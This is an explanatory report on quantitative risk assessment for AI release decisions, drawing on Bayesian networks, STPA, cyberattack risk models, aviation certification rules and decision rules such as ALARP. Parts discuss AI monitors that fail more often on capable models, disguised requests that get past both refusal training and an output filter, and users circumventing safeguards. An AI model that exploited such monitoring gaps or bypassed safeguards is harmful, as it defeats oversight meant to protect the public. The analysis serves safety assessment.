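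AI developers could easily repeat the mistake of looking only at damaged flights. A database of AI incidents records which factors were present when something went wrong, but not how often the same factors were present without harm. Data on cyberattacks have a similar gap. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, note that attackers publish little, and mostly about successful attacks, while modelling risk also requires data on failed ones.

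A developer can produce complete data in the laboratory, for example by running simulated attacks with and without internet access and with each safeguard on and off. Regression can then estimate how these settings interact, but only in their effect on success in the simulation. The number of combinations is another limit, since ten factors that are each present or absent have 1,024 combinations. Developers may also be unwilling to test the most dangerous ones.

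### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* can combine test results, historical data and expert judgement in one model. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node with incoming arrows has a *conditional probability table*, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its causes.

An example network has three nodes: how good a model is at hacking, whether its monitor fails to notice attacks, and whether serious harm occurs within a year. Arrows run from hacking skill to the other two nodes, and from monitor failure to harm. The table gives all the numbers, which are invented.

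| Hacking skill | Chance of this skill level | Chance that the monitor fails | Chance of harm if the monitor works | Chance of harm if the monitor fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| High | 30% | 20% | 1% | 30% |

For a highly skilled model, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 1% = 6.8%. For a less skilled one, it is 0.02 × 0.2% + 0.98 × 0.1%, or about 0.1%. Weighting these by the chance of each skill level gives an overall risk of 2.1%.

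The last two columns of the table show the interaction, since high skill and a failed monitor together are far worse than either alone. The third column shows the dependence, since the monitor fails more often on skilled models. If the analyst ignored the dependence and used the monitor's average failure rate of 7.4% for both rows, the calculated overall risk would be 1.0%, less than half the correct figure. With an acceptance limit of 1.5%, the analyst would then wrongly judge the risk acceptable.

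The UK AI Security Institute has found that more capable models are harder to monitor, which is a reason not to treat capability and safeguard failure as independent.

New evidence also updates the network's probabilities. If tests show that the model is highly skilled, the estimate rises from 2.1% to 6.8%. Evidence about an effect changes the probability of its cause, so learning that the monitor has failed raises the chance that the model is highly skilled from 30% to 81%, because the monitor fails mostly on skilled models.

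Changing one number at a time shows which improvements would reduce the risk most. Halving the monitor's failure rate on skilled models cuts the overall risk from 2.1% to 1.2%, while making the monitor perfect on less skilled models changes it very little.

The tables double in size with each added yes-or-no cause, so a node with ten such causes needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. A common shortcut, the *noisy-OR* gate, needs only one number per cause: the chance *p* that this cause alone produces the effect. The probability of the effect is then 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the causes present.

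This shortcut assumes that each cause acts separately, which removes the interaction the analyst may be looking for. In the example, one cause leads to harm 1% of the time and another 0.2% of the time. The shortcut would give a combined risk of 1.2%, while the full table has 30%. The shortcut is reasonable when the causes are alternative ways into a computer system, but not when they are a capability and the failure of the safeguard that contains it.

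The arrows in a Bayesian network also cannot form a loop, so the network can represent attackers and defenders responding to each other only if the analyst repeats the nodes for successive periods. This multiplies the number of probabilities to estimate.

### Harm when no component has failed

The methods above are mostly for finding things that go wrong, such as a filter failing. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents in complex systems happen even though every part does what its designers specified, because the parts work together in an unsafe way.

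Leveson's examples include the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most probable explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. The software treated the signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines while the craft was still well above the surface. A fault tree with "leg fails" and "software fails" at the bottom could easily have missed this interaction, because the legs and the software each behaved as designed.

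*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident. It treats safety as a matter of control, and has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
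4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, including through missing or misleading information.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to move prescriptions from an old computer system to a new one, and a monitor pauses the agent if it deletes unusually many records. One night the agent deletes a ward's prescriptions from the old system, which triggers the monitor to pause it before it can write them to the new one. In the morning the nurses find no prescriptions, and patients miss their medicine. The agent followed its instructions, the monitor worked as designed, and the nurses used the right system.

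Step 3 has four standard ways for a command to be unsafe. Applied to the pause, they give:

| How the command can be unsafe | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The agent goes on copying wrong doses |
| It comes when it does harm | The pause leaves a ward with no prescriptions |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The pause comes after the agent has deleted the only correct copy |
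| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent restarts before anyone has checked the records |

Step 4 would then show, without any probability estimates, that the monitor gets no information about half-finished transfers. The fix, which also needs no probabilities, is a design rule that the agent must write and check the new record before deleting the old one.

But without probabilities, STPA cannot show whether the residual risk is below a limit. It also depends on a good picture of the control structure, which is difficult to draw for a model that thousands of companies connect to their own tools. Koessler and Schuett value STPA's view of the whole system, but they only encourage AI companies to use it, whereas they strongly recommend structured expert forecasting. For a go/no-go decision, STPA is most useful early, when a developer is still deciding what a quantitative model should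 contain.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring methods of this family to AI. Assessors look systematically for hazards, trace the steps from each hazard to harm, both forwards and backwards, and record their reasoning in a workbook. For the likelihood of a harmful scenario, they multiply three probabilities:

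P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The later terms are conditional probabilities, so the formula handles dependence correctly if assessors estimate them as such. An assessor who bases the chance of misuse on experience with weaker models would again be treating the risk factors as independent.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad likelihood bands that span orders of magnitude instead of precise figures. The bands reflect how little is known, but the uncertainty grows when the probabilities are multiplied. If each of the three probabilities is known only to within a factor of ten, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000. Such an estimate may be precise enough to separate an extreme risk from a negligible one, but not to settle a close decision.

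In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's contribution to cyberattacks becomes intolerable. They criticise developers' existing thresholds as yes-or-no limits on capability that use vague words like "meaningful" and seldom include probabilities. The nodes in their example network for phishing include the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email.

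Jackson and colleagues use the phishing network only to illustrate structure, not to estimate a risk. They also collect evidence that could supply its probabilities, such as an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated phishing messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. They propose weighting an expert's judgement as if it came from a certain number of observations. For example, an expert's estimate of 20%, weighted as 10 observations, counts as 2 successes in 10. If 12 of 30 attempts in the field then succeed, the combined estimate is 14 in 40, or 35%.

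Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values for the uncertain inputs, can run on expert estimates, inside a Bayesian network or outside one. Jackson and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast when they prefer Bayesian networks partly because these can work with scarce data, while simulation typically needs historical records. A Bayesian network makes the judgements consistent but doesn't make up for missing evidence. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, there is still no standard way to turn the results of AI tests into probabilities.

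The fullest attempt so far to supply the numbers is the cyberattack study by Murray and colleagues. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, the expected yearly damage in dollars is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every step. The study compares a world without useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can solve every task in two sets of hacking tests. The October 2025 case is now more than a year old and no longer represents the best AI available.

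Because the models multiply the factors, a small increase in each can produce a large increase in risk. If an attack has ten steps and AI raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 60%, the chance of completing all ten rises about sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The models therefore contain strong interaction on the additive scale, but none on the multiplicative scale except where the experts include it in their estimates. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the extra risk across the nine models, which is a reason to monitor more than one.

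#### Where the numbers come from

The figures for a world without AI come from news reports, government agencies, security companies and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. Murray and colleagues report in their methodology paper that they checked this process by secretly altering three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer.

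No data link a score on a hacking test to the number of real attacks, so estimating the effect of AI requires judgement. The researchers invited 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, the one for ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. Each expert gave 50 estimates, then revised them after the group discussed its differences. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the one for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

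For the other eight models, the researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware model, which human experts had also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplied together, these differences could make the human estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times the simulated one.

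Nobody knows which group is closer to the truth. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants worried that few people have expertise in both AI and a particular field of risk. They were interested in using simulated experts instead, but some noted that the method lacks empirical validation. Even if the two groups agreed, both could be wrong.

#### How the models treat dependence

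Each step's chance of success is conditional on the step before, which is sound if an attacker can reach a step only by completing all the earlier ones. Linking the steps to the same test scores also captures some of what they have in common. Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so one expert's high estimates aren't mixed with another's low ones.

According to the methodology paper, the models also do not measure how an attack's chance of success affects the number of criminals who try it, though more will probably try if success becomes more likely. Suppose it is equally likely that 100 attackers each have a 1% chance of success, or that 1,000 attackers each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is the average of 1 and 100, which is 50.5. Multiplying the average number of attackers, 550, by the average chance, 5.5%, gives only about 30. Murray and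 colleagues could have used copulas to model such links but left them out for simplicity.

For a deployment decision, the cyberattack study's largest omission is safeguards. It assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, because determined users could get around the protections of even the leading models. To account for safeguards, the study suggests also multiplying by the chance of getting around them. That chance should be conditional on the model's capability, or the calculation will repeat the error in the monitor example.

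#### How uncertain the results are

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, it lowered it. The simulated experts thought that AI tools of that time might get in the way of skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the way the method calculates averages from a range:

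average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI is most likely $1 million, but could be anything from $0.2 million to $20 million. The average is about $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely figure to $1.2 million for an attack with AI, but gives a range of only $0.8 million to $2 million, the average drops to about $1.3 million. The modelled risk falls by about two thirds even though the most likely damage has risen.

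The human estimates have a long upper tail. In the ransomware model, the average increase in risk is higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, so a minority of very bad outcomes accounts for much of the expected damage. The models probably still understate extreme events, because the experts described their uncertainty about averages, not about the worst single attack. Murray and colleagues recognise that a decision-maker may prefer a curve showing the probability that damage will exceed any given amount, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

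The nine scenarios also cover only part of the total risk from releasing an AI model. They are deliberately narrow so that they are easier to estimate, and they leave out attacks that only AI would make possible. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but they consider the risk models useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

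## How does aviation set limits on combinations of failures?

Aviation regulators have spent more than fifty years deciding which combinations of failures an aircraft must survive. Their main rule for large aeroplanes limits the probability of each dangerous outcome, rather than using an aggregate score. It also sets separate limits for combinations that would seem acceptable if overall probability were the only test.

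### The rule for a new design

In the US, a manufacturer must comply with federal aviation regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will certify a new design. The rule, which the FAA revised in August 2024, covers *failure conditions*, which are the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people aboard. It requires more severe failure conditions to be rarer.

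| Failure condition | Effect | Required probability | Usual figure per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

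The regulation, published in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), defines the probabilities in words. "Extremely improbable" means nobody expects the condition to occur in the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The figures come from the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

A single failure must also never cause a catastrophic condition. The manufacturer has to assume that any one part, however reliable, can fail on any flight. The only exceptions are failures so implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them. The manufacturer may not use a probability estimate to show that a failure is that implausible.

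Under the guidance, several failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If two pumps run on the same power supply and losing it stops both, their failures count as one. The manufacturer cannot assume independence and multiply the probabilities of the separate failures. The FAA lists common causes to look for, including fires, leaking fluids, maintenance errors and sensors that feed several systems. Engineers examine each zone of the aircraft for parts that could damage their neighbours, study outside events such as bird strikes, and check for errors that could affect several parts at once.

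The guidance also warns that failure conditions rated minor or major individually can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. Manufacturers must therefore assess systems in relation to each other as well as separately.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells it, British regulators reasoned as follows:

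1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the design of aircraft systems, so catastrophes from that source should happen less than once in ten million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions, so each can have a hundredth of that budget, or one in a billion.

The Concorde standard included only the first two steps. Regulators added the third step in later British rules because summing the probabilities of every hazard had proved impractical. The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and still uses it.

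The figure of a hundred conditions was an assumption. If a modern aircraft had 300, each exactly at its limit, every one would pass but the total would be three times the original budget. The FAA defends the one-in-a-billion limit on the grounds that it has worked in service, alongside designs that tolerate failures and engineers' judgement. The FAA does not treat the limit as a target for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

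No manufacturer could confirm the figure by flying, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers have to estimate it by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts, so proving that those parts fail independently is very important.

### Two failures, one of them hidden

A latent failure, such as a backup valve that has jammed without anyone noticing, can persist for many flights before a second failure occurs. MathPages' *Quantifying Latent Risk*, by someone who helped write the industry's guidelines on safety assessment, gives an example. Suppose a hidden failure that leaves an aircraft one step from catastrophe arises seven times in the life of a fleet. If mechanics check for it every 10 flights, the fleet makes about 70 flights in that state, compared with about 70,000 if they check every 10,000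 flights. The risk is a thousand times greater with the less frequent checks, even though the failure rate is the same.

The probability that a hidden, or latent, failure is present just before a check is roughly its hourly rate multiplied by the hours since the last check. Before 2024, according to the FAA, US regulations did not stop it from certifying an aircraft in which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate such latent failures where practical and otherwise minimize how long they can go undetected.

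Paragraph (b)(5) sets stricter conditions for a catastrophe that results from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding protection is impractical. Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining probability of catastrophe must be remote, or about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The hidden failures that could combine with any one active failure must have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The overall limit of 10⁻⁹ still applies.

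In the table below, the first two pairs are the FAA's own examples, and the others show what each limit adds.

| Probability that the hidden failure is present | Rate of the second failure per hour | Combined rate per hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes |
| 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: the hidden failure is too common |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails: the second failure is too frequent |
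| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ | Fails: the combined rate is too high |

The first four pairs have the same combined rate, so a rule based only on the product would allow them all. With the third pair, the hidden failure could be present on one flight in ten. On those flights, one more failure would be catastrophic, which is the situation the ban on single failures is meant to prevent. Safety would depend on a claim that one part fails only once in a hundred million hours, which is very hard to check.

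With the fourth pair, the hidden failure is extremely rare, but anyone on an aircraft that has it faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every hour, a million times the normal limit. The fleet average looks fine because so few aircraft are affected. The design also leaves almost no protection if the estimate for the hidden failure is wrong, for example because mechanics have been making the same mistake on every aircraft.

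The FAA works through a larger example with several pairs of failures. In one pair, the hidden failure arises four times in a million hours, and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so its probability reaches 4 in 1,000. That makes the pair unacceptable, although its combined probability is only one in a billion per flight. Checking every 250 hours would bring the hidden failure's probability down to the limit of 1 in 1,000. In another case, two parts are each paired with the same hidden failure. One part fails once in 100,000 hours, which would be acceptable alone, but the other fails twice as often. Their rates add up to three times the limit, so both pairs are unacceptable.

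These extra limits apply only to pairs of failures. The FAA had proposed capping the probability of every significant latent failure at 1 in 1,000, but the avionics company Garmin objected that the cap would apply even where a catastrophe required four or five failures. The FAA moved the 1 in 1,000 figure into its guidance as one way to comply. The final rule closely follows the one the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted in January 2020.

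### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these limits depend on how severe the manufacturer thinks a failure condition is, and that often depends on what the pilots will do. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on crew error. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response is not too demanding, the manufacturer may assume in its calculation that they will always respond correctly.

One Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS, which used only one such sensor at a time, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

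The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's safety assessment in a September 2019 report. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly counteract it. Because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, this assumption made it acceptable for MCAS to rely on one sensor. The newer limits on pairs of failures would not have prevented this, because they too apply only to conditions rated catastrophic.

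Boeing had tested its assumption about the pilots' response in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure that would set off MCAS. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, which made it harder for the pilots to understand what was happening. Their response was therefore not independent of the sensor failure, although the assessment had treated it as reliable.

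Suppose, hypothetically, that a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flight hours. To keep the rate of catastrophe at one in a billion flight hours, pilots can fail to recover from at most one in 10,000 false readings. If the confusion makes them fail one time in ten, there is one catastrophe per million flight hours, a thousand times the limit.

The assumption had some support. The day before the Indonesian crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS was using, and landed safely. But Boeing had evidence against it. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. Most of the aircraft also had a latent failure. An alert that should have shown that the two sensors disagreed did not work, because the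 software had tied it to an optional display.

Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not activate repeatedly. A 2020 act of Congress also led the FAA to put more emphasis on pilot response times in its guidance. Manufacturers should now check that pilots will notice a warning and can act in time, and consider what happens if they respond late or not at all.

### Deciding before each flight

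Even when an aircraft is certified, someone must decide before each flight whether to go. A *flight risk assessment tool* is a form for adding up risk points for the pilot, the aircraft, the weather and any outside pressure to fly. For example, a pilot might get three points for sleeping badly, four for low cloud and two for having an important client waiting. A low total means the flight can go ahead, a medium total means the pilot must reduce the risk or consult a manager, and a high total means the flight is cancelled. US regulations require helicopter ambulance operators to analyse the risk before each flight and to find out whether another operator has already refused the job.

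There is little firm evidence that these forms prevent accidents. Experienced people usually set the points by judgement, so a total does not correspond to a known probability. The person filling in the form may also be the one under pressure to fly. The form may help mainly by making the pilot stop and think, and by giving them a reason to call someone.

The helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others in California in January 2020 shows how a separate condition can require precautions even when the total risk score is low. The pilot flew into cloud and became disoriented. Earlier that morning, the pilot had filled in a risk form that put the flight in the low-risk category, but did not update it with the latest weather. The NTSB found that the total would still have been low after an update, but the new weather entry would have required the pilot to consult the director of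 operations and prepare an alternative plan.

Statistical models of runway accidents use data instead of assigned points. *Analysis of Aircraft Overruns and Undershoots for Runway Safety Areas*, a 2008 report from the US Airport Cooperative Research Program, compared accidents and incidents with a large sample of normal flights. Including normal flights avoids the mistake in the Challenger discussion, where engineers looked mainly at the flights with damage. The models use logistic regression on factors such as wind, visibility, snow and type of aircraft. Given one accident flight and one normal flight, they assign the higher risk to the accident flight more than 80% of the time.

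That is good enough for deciding how much clear ground to leave beyond a runway, but not for cancelling individual flights. Suppose one landing in a million ends in an overrun, and the tenth of landings that a model rates as riskiest includes 60% of the overruns. An airline that cancelled those landings would cancel about 167,000 for each overrun it prevented. The 2008 models also add up the effects of the factors without product terms, so in these models snow multiplies the odds of an overrun by the same amount whatever the wind. Airlines also set fixed limits for such combinations, for example a lower maximum crosswind when the runway is slippery.

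### What carries over to AI

The most useful part of section 25.1309 for AI developers may be the burden of proof, which they can apply without knowing failure rates. In the earlier example of a chatbot with refusal training and an output filter, one way of disguising a request could get past both. Under the aviation rule, the two safeguards would count as one. If the harm were catastrophic, the developer could not justify releasing the chatbot by arguing that such disguises are rare. The developer would need another safeguard that the same disguise could not defeat, such as restricting access to vetted users.

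Developers could also limit how long safeguards stay broken unnoticed. Suppose a monitor silently stops working about once in 1,000 days. If the developer sends it a test attack every day, the chance that it is broken at any given time is at most about 1 in 1,000. With a test every 100 days, that chance can reach about 1 in 10. This works for breakdowns, but not for weaknesses present since release. For example, daily tests in English will not reveal that a filter has never worked in another language.

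The numerical limits are harder to apply to AI because a new model may behave differently from the one before it, whereas aircraft engineers can often use the service record of similar parts. For new kinds of aircraft system without adequate data, the FAA recommends extra caution in the analysis or design, which the manufacturer can relax as evidence from service comes in. A staged release of an AI system could follow the same principle.

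The FAA's definition of outside events also excludes sabotage and other deliberate acts, so it doesn't cover misuse. People who misuse AI search for the combination that works, which means an average failure rate says little about the risk. The FAA's approach to ordinary icing, which an aircraft has to be able to handle, fits misuse better. Its guidance sets the probability of such icing at 1. An AI developer could likewise assume that someone will attempt every known kind of attack, and ask whether the remaining safeguards are enough.

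Aviation regulators have not yet settled how to certify machine learning. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that conventional certification requires engineers to trace every software function to a written requirement and test it. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, points out that in machine learning, developers infer functions from data instead of coding them from requirements. There may be no requirement that describes how a vision system should respond to each possible image.

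EASA (2026) adds that such systems can be sensitive to changes in data or operating conditions, and that operators may trust them too much or too little. It warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The 737 MAX accidents had already shown this for conventional software.

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. They cover systems that assist or work with people, and set general requirements for safety evidence, human factors and ethics. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its draft guidance to advanced automation, in which an AI system may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

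The United States is at an earlier stage. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". A US government research report from June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

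The American and European standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing a joint technical standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development in June 2026.

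## Which rule should turn several risk estimates into a yes or a no?

Two people can agree on every risk estimate for an AI system and still disagree about releasing it, because they apply different decision rules. For severe harms, the safest approach is to set limits on dangerous combinations of risk factors and on total risk, and to weigh benefits against drawbacks only among options within those limits. This approach sometimes blocks a system that would do more good than harm, and the case for it weakens as risk estimates become more accurate.

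### Five rules and three systems

Suppose a company can release one of three AI agents that maintain customers' computer networks, or wait. Its main worry is that someone will use the agent to attack those networks, which would cost $1 billion. Suppose also that the yearly chance of an attack is 10% times the share of hacking tests the agent can solve times the share of users whose identity the company has not checked.

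| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests solved | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Unchecked users | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Expected yearly harm | $20m | $4m | $2m |
| Yearly benefit | $60m | $40m | $10m |
| Benefit minus expected harm | $40m | $36m | $8m |

A gate is an acceptance criterion whose failure blocks deployment whatever the other results. The company could use any of these rules:

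1. Lowest expected loss. For each option *a*, including waiting, multiply the loss L in every outcome *s* by the probability of that outcome, counting benefits as negative losses. Choose the option with the smallest total, Σ P(s | a) L(s, a).
2. A gate on every factor. Deploy only if each factor is within its own limit, here 60% for hacking tests and 50% for unchecked users.
3. A limit on the combination. Deploy only if the joint risk model puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1% or less.
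4. Gates followed by trade-offs. Discard every option that breaks the 1% limit, then choose the lowest expected loss among the rest.
5. Risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Refuse any system above an upper limit, again 1% here. Below it, add every available safeguard unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

| Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss | A |
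| A gate on every factor | A or C |
| A limit on the combination | B or C |
| Gates followed by trade-offs | B |
| ALARP | C as it is, or B with one more safeguard |

System A has the lowest expected loss because its benefit is so large. But A would be no better than B if the true yearly chance of an attack were 2.4% instead of 2%, and few risk models for AI are that accurate.

Separate gates for each factor give the oddest result. They admit A, the riskiest system, because it is middling on both factors, and block B for its hacking skill, although the company has checked nearly all of its users. If the company tightened the gates to 40% and 25%, no system that passed both could exceed a 1% risk. But B would still fail, and so would an agent that solved 5% of the tests and was open to everyone, even though its risk would be only 0.5%.

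A limit on the combination avoids both errors, but it requires a joint risk model and does not show whether B or C is better. Comparing their expected losses shows that B is better.

ALARP comes from British safety law. *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), quotes a 1949 judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and may leave out a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE also quotes a court's view that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

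Suppose one more safeguard for B would cost $3 million and halve its risk, removing $2 million of expected harm a year. The safeguard fails a plain comparison of costs and benefits, but ALARP requires it because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The only further safeguard for C costs $20 million and removes $1 million of expected harm, so the company can leave it out. The court's definition contains no figure, so there would be plenty of room to argue about whether ALARP requires a safeguard that costs five times its benefit.

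HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the framework's three regions of risk (unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable) to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations. According to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, these regions also apply to risks that nobody can quantify. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says that if a measure moves risk to other people, the owner should subtract that risk from the measure's benefits. A developer whose strict filters drove users to a less safe rival would have to count the resulting risk against the filters.

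### Gates in practice

Jhpiego's *The Deployable AI Index*, a scoring method for health systems, gives an AI system a score of zero if its security or reliability falls below a minimum. A high cost only lowers the score, because a hospital may be able to negotiate the price or find more money. Whether a hospital could fix a shortfall in this way is a sensible test of which factors need a minimum.

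The index's worked case, an AI that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, shows how easily a minimum score can go unenforced. The hospital scores 2 out of 5 for its workflows, below the 2.5 required for a pilot. Jhpiego still labels the system ready for a pilot, even though it calculates a total of 0.018 out of 1 and its own scale puts readiness for small pilots at 0.25.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, conclude that when no option passes every gate, the developer should change the options, for example by adding safeguards, instead of searching longer for a compromise. They also show that a random mixture of options may pass even when no single option does. In their example, none of three options satisfies all three parties, but all three parties accept a mixture that uses the options 25%, 60% and 15% of the time, because each party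 judges the average.

A company could create such a mixture by sending some requests to a cautious model and the rest to a more capable one. For severe harms, this is a poor way to pass a gate, because anyone exposed to the riskier model faces its full risk. The average hides this, just as a fleet average hides the few aircraft with a latent failure.

### When harms can simply be added

To calculate an expected loss, the decision-maker needs a loss for every outcome, including those with several harms at once. The easiest method is to add the losses from the separate harms. Whether that is right depends on the decision-maker's preferences, which a choice between two coin flips can test. Take an epidemic and a long failure of hospital computers:

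- **Coin 1:** heads brings both harms, tails brings neither.
- **Coin 2:** heads brings only the epidemic, tails brings only the computer failure.

Suppose a toss of coin 1 leads to either both an epidemic and a hospital computer failure or neither, while a toss of coin 2 leads to exactly one of them. Each harm has a 50% chance with either coin. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) proved that someone who is indifferent between the gambles in every such pair can add the values of the separate consequences. Most people would probably prefer coin 2 here, because hospitals without computers would struggle to treat the victims of an epidemic. Adding the two losses would then understate how bad the combination is. People might instead prefer coin 1 if the harms were two attacks that would each shut down the same bank, because the second attack would add little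 harm and coin 1 offers a chance of escaping both.

The standard formula for cases that fail the test comes from the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, who set out the theory in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). Let the total loss L run from 0, for no harm, to 1, for both harms at their worst. Let *l*₁ and *l*₂ be the severity of each harm on the same scale, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ the total loss if only that harm occurs, at its worst. Then:

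L = k₁l₁ + k₂l₂ + K k₁k₂l₁l₂, where K = (1 − k₁ − k₂) / (k₁k₂)

The formula is called multiplicative because it can be written as 1 + KL = (1 + Kk₁l₁)(1 + Kk₂l₂). If K is zero, the losses add. A positive K means the harms are worse together, and a negative K means they partly overlap. Panchal's *Multi-attribute Utility Theory* gives the formula for utilities, which measure how good an outcome is. The formula for losses has the same form, but K has the opposite sign.

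Suppose the epidemic alone has a loss of 0.3 and the computer failure alone 0.2, so K is about 8.3. One AI system brings a 1% chance of each harm, but never both. Another brings a 1% chance of both together. Adding the losses gives each system an expected loss of 0.005. The multiplicative formula also gives 0.005 for the first system, but 0.01 for the second. So a decision-maker needs to know how often the harms coincide, as well as how likely each one is, unless the losses can be added.

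For more than two harms, the formula becomes 1 + KL = Π(1 + Kkᵢlᵢ), and K is the non-zero solution of 1 + K = Π(1 + Kkᵢ). If each of four harms alone is a tenth as bad as all four together, K is about 6.6. Two of the harms together then give a loss of 0.27 and three give 0.54, whereas addition would give 0.2 and 0.3.

*Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) states two conditions that together justify either the additive or the multiplicative form. Trade-offs between two harms must not depend on the levels of the other harms, and preferences among gambles on one harm must not depend on them either. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* notes that it is reasonable to expect people to check such conditions, because each question involves at most two factors.

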